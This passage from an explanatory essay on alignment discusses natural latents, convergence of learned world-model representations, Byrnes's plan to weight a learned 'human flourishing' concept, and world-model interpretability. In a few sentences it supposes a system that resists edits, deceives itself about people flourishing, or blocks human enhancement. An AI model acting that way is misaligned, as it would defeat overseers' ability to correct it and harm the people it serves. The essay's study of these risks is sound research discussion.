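Under mediation, someone who knows Λ learns nothing more about X₂ from seeing X₁. Under redundancy, either observation alone is enough to work out Λ. For example, if X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two distant parts of a gas in equilibrium, either part is enough to work out the temperature. Once the temperature is known, the molecules in one part carry no further information about those in the other.

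If Alice's variable Λ is a natural latent, it is a function of Bob's variable, whatever Bob's model looks like. This is because X₁ and X₂ both contain the information in Λ, and Bob's variable has to account for everything they share. The converse also holds. If Λ is a function of any hidden variable Bob could use, it must be computable from X₁ alone, because Bob could use X₁ itself, which trivially explains what X₁ and X₂ have in common. By the same argument, Λ must be computable from X₂ alone.

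Without redundancy, a concept in one model may have no translation in another. If X₁ and X₂ are single flips of a biased coin, the bias explains the connection between them, but one flip isn't enough to determine the bias. So if Bob's model stores only the first flip, nothing in it corresponds to Alice's concept of bias.

The theorem tolerates small errors, which Wentworth and Lorell illustrate with two batches of 1,000 coin flips. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the side that comes up more often differs between the batches only about 2% of the time. The more common side is therefore almost redundant across the batches, and any variable that explains the connection between them nearly determines which side it is.

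Several of these assumptions may not hold for systems in this field. The theorem requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, but LeWorldModel lost the ball in Pong altogether. Even when the theorem applies, it guarantees only that a translation exists. The translation might be a complicated nonlinear function, which would be hard to find and would not give a planner a direction to follow.

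Natural latents also do not always exist. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ satisfy a deterministic constraint, f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), and are otherwise independent. Many things people care about may not satisfy the redundancy condition. For example, neither a photograph of someone's smile nor a recording of their voice determines whether they are happy.

### Evidence that networks converge

Wentworth and Lorell also point to signs of convergence in practice. Children learn new words from a handful of examples, which suggests they already have most of the concepts the words could refer to. Researchers find features in neural networks that people can recognise, and can sometimes graft parts of one network onto another. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which says that networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable.

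In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this with DINO-WM in five simulated environments. They trained predictors with the same design on top of different frozen encoders. One encoder, ResNet, was an older convolutional design. The rest were transformers: DINOv2 in several sizes; SigLIP, which learned from captioned images; and MAE, which learned by reconstructing images.

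To compare two predictors, they took a recorded situation, listed the situations with the most similar internal states in each predictor, and measured how much the two lists overlapped. As the reference, they used the predictor that had planned best overall, which had the smallest DINOv2 encoder. During training, the SigLIP and MAE predictors became more similar to this reference in most environments. The overlap usually fell when a predictor first transformed its encoder's output and then often rose again with training, so the predictors had not simply inherited the similarity from their encoders.

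The ResNet predictor showed no clear convergence, and poor performance does not fully explain this. It succeeded only 26% of the time on Push-T, but it reached 76% of the goals in PointMaze, slightly more than the predictors with the three larger DINOv2 encoders. Apparently, two world models can do equally well on a task without organising situations in the same way. The convergence among the other predictors is also weaker evidence than it seems, since all the predictors shared one design and one training objective.

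Li and colleagues also joined layers from two trained predictors with a small adapter network. For several pairs, planning still worked with limited loss. This shows that one network's states can be translated into another's, and it is better evidence of a usable translation than similar neighbours are, although the translation required a trained adapter. It does not show that either network has a concept a person would recognise.

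Researchers also disagree about what converges. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) narrows the claim to local neighbourhoods, meaning that capable models converge on which inputs they represent as most alike. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that earlier comparisons of local and global similarity changed both the scale and the kind of structure they measured at once. If only neighbourhoods converge, two models could both represent two scenes as nearly identical but still differ in long distances and directions. An offset from one model would then be of little use in the other.

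*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar structure doesn't establish similar meaning either. Suppose two networks learn from photographs in which cows always stand on grass. Their internal states might match closely, but both could be responding to the grass rather than the cows. The paper suggests studying how a network uses a representation in a task, which a causal test does and a probe does not.

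*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) raises the more basic doubt that good performance may hide a badly organised representation. It hypothesises that ordinary training tends to split the information behind one concept into disconnected pieces and to entangle those pieces with unrelated functions. If so, a researcher who changed one piece of a network's concept of honesty would leave other pieces untouched and might alter something irrelevant. The idea grew out of little-known observations in neuroevolution, which produces networks by selection and mutation. It remains a hypothesis about training in general, but the maze-solving network's scattered copies of the cheese's position would fit it.

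### Attaching value to a learned concept

Some researchers propose to use whatever human concepts a system has learned as its goals. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, describes a future system in which a world model produces thoughts and a separate value function scores them. As a simple approximation, the value of a thought is a weighted sum over the concepts in it:

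V = Σ wᵢ cᵢ

Here cᵢ is how active concept i is, and wᵢ is the concept's weight in the system's goal. These weights are like those in successor features, but they apply to learned concepts.

Byrnes compares the plan to what happens when a teenager's idol announces that the moon is wonderful. The teenager's weight on "moon" rises, and moon posters, moon trading cards and a career as an astronaut all become more attractive. If a thought's value were a plain sum of the weights on its concepts, blowing up the moon would become more attractive too, because that thought also contains the moon. Byrnes expects the value of that thought to be negative, because it depends on the change from a moon that exists to one that doesn't, though he is somewhat uncertain about the details.

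Under this plan, developers train the system until it has learned the concept of human flourishing from human language. They then find the activations that represent it, give the concept a very high weight, and perhaps set all other weights to zero.

Byrnes raises most of the objections himself. If developers look for neurons that respond when someone in a video says "human flourishing", they may find the concept of a person saying those words. To check, the developers would need to study when the neurons are active and what they connect to. If every other weight were zero, the system might neglect to recharge its battery, so useful habits would have to regain some value, and those habits might then compete with the intended goal. The developers also have to edit the system after it has learned the concept but before it can resist.

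Another worry is that the system might deceive itself into believing that people are flourishing. Byrnes replies that it would use its present values to judge any plan to deceive itself, and so would reject the plan, just as someone who loves the moon wouldn't accept a paper disc on the ceiling as a substitute. One reader countered that people accept such substitutes all the time, as when some bodybuilders inject oil to make their muscles look bigger. If a person's concept of the moon already includes the paper disc, judging by their present values will preserve the mistake.

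The plan doesn't solve the problem of ontology change. As the system learns more, the associations that make up "human flourishing" may start to favour different outcomes, and the developers can't control which associations it will follow. For example, it might try to stop people from enhancing themselves because enhanced people would no longer fit its concept of a human. A weighted sum also has no stopping point, so a strong search could favour plans that wrongly activate the concept. Byrnes says he doesn't know whether the plan would lead to a good future, but he knows of no better plan.

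Seth Herd, another alignment researcher, groups this plan with others that select goals from what a system has already learned, such as retargeting the search and giving a language-model agent its goals in plain words. The usual alternative is to build up a goal through rewards. Herd compares that to teaching an alien about kindness only through examples, from which it might learn something closer to charity. If the teacher could partly read the alien's mind, they could wait until it thought of kindness and tell it that this was what they meant.

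Herd mainly argues that a system learns more from prediction than from reward, because each prediction error is a vector of corrections while a reward is a single number. Concepts learned by prediction should therefore be richer. But a rich concept can still generalise badly, and its effect can change if any part of the network keeps learning. For this reason, Herd prefers a modest goal, roughly "do what I mean, and check with me", rather than a full account of human values. People can then still correct a poor choice, provided the system has understood the goal correctly.

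### Interpreting the world model first

All of these proposals depend on finding the right concept. Thane Ruthenis (2023), in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, argues that researchers should focus on interpreting a system's world model and don't need to interpret its plans, habits or existing goals. Once they found a suitable concept, they could retrain the system to pursue it. They could also keep only the world model and train a new policy on top of it, which would avoid any goals the old policy had acquired.

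Ruthenis expects the world model to be the easiest part to interpret. A planner and many separate habits all use it, so its concepts should have a consistent format, which researchers could decode once instead of interpreting features one at a time. The internal workings of a habit don't need a consistent format, because no other part uses them.

LeWorldModel suggests that a shared format helps less than this. Its predictor and planner use the same 192 numbers, so they share a format by design, but researchers still needed labelled positions to find the dot.

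Ruthenis also cites evidence against a unified world model in current language models. After researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it wrote about the tower as if it were there, but didn't mention the tower when the topic was Rome. Edits to facts about cheese likewise didn't carry over to particular kinds of cheese. Ruthenis suspects that researchers have failed to recognise the unified model, or that systems develop one only once they are more capable. Either explanation could be right, but both make the proposal hard to test on current systems.

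Even a perfectly organised world model can divide the same things in several ways. It might group people by nationality, profession or political movement. Each grouping is useful, but nobody can recover the concept "mathematician" from concepts for nationalities. Ruthenis doesn't regard this as a serious problem, since all the groupings reflect real patterns.

Readers of the essay were less sure. One pointed out that, depending on how the system was trained, a world model may contain several concepts that roughly match one human concept and none that match another. Another expected researchers to find reliable pointers to chairs but not to human values. On either view, the search for a goal has to begin during training, when designers can still influence which concepts the system learns, because interpretation can't recover a distinction that the encoder has discarded.
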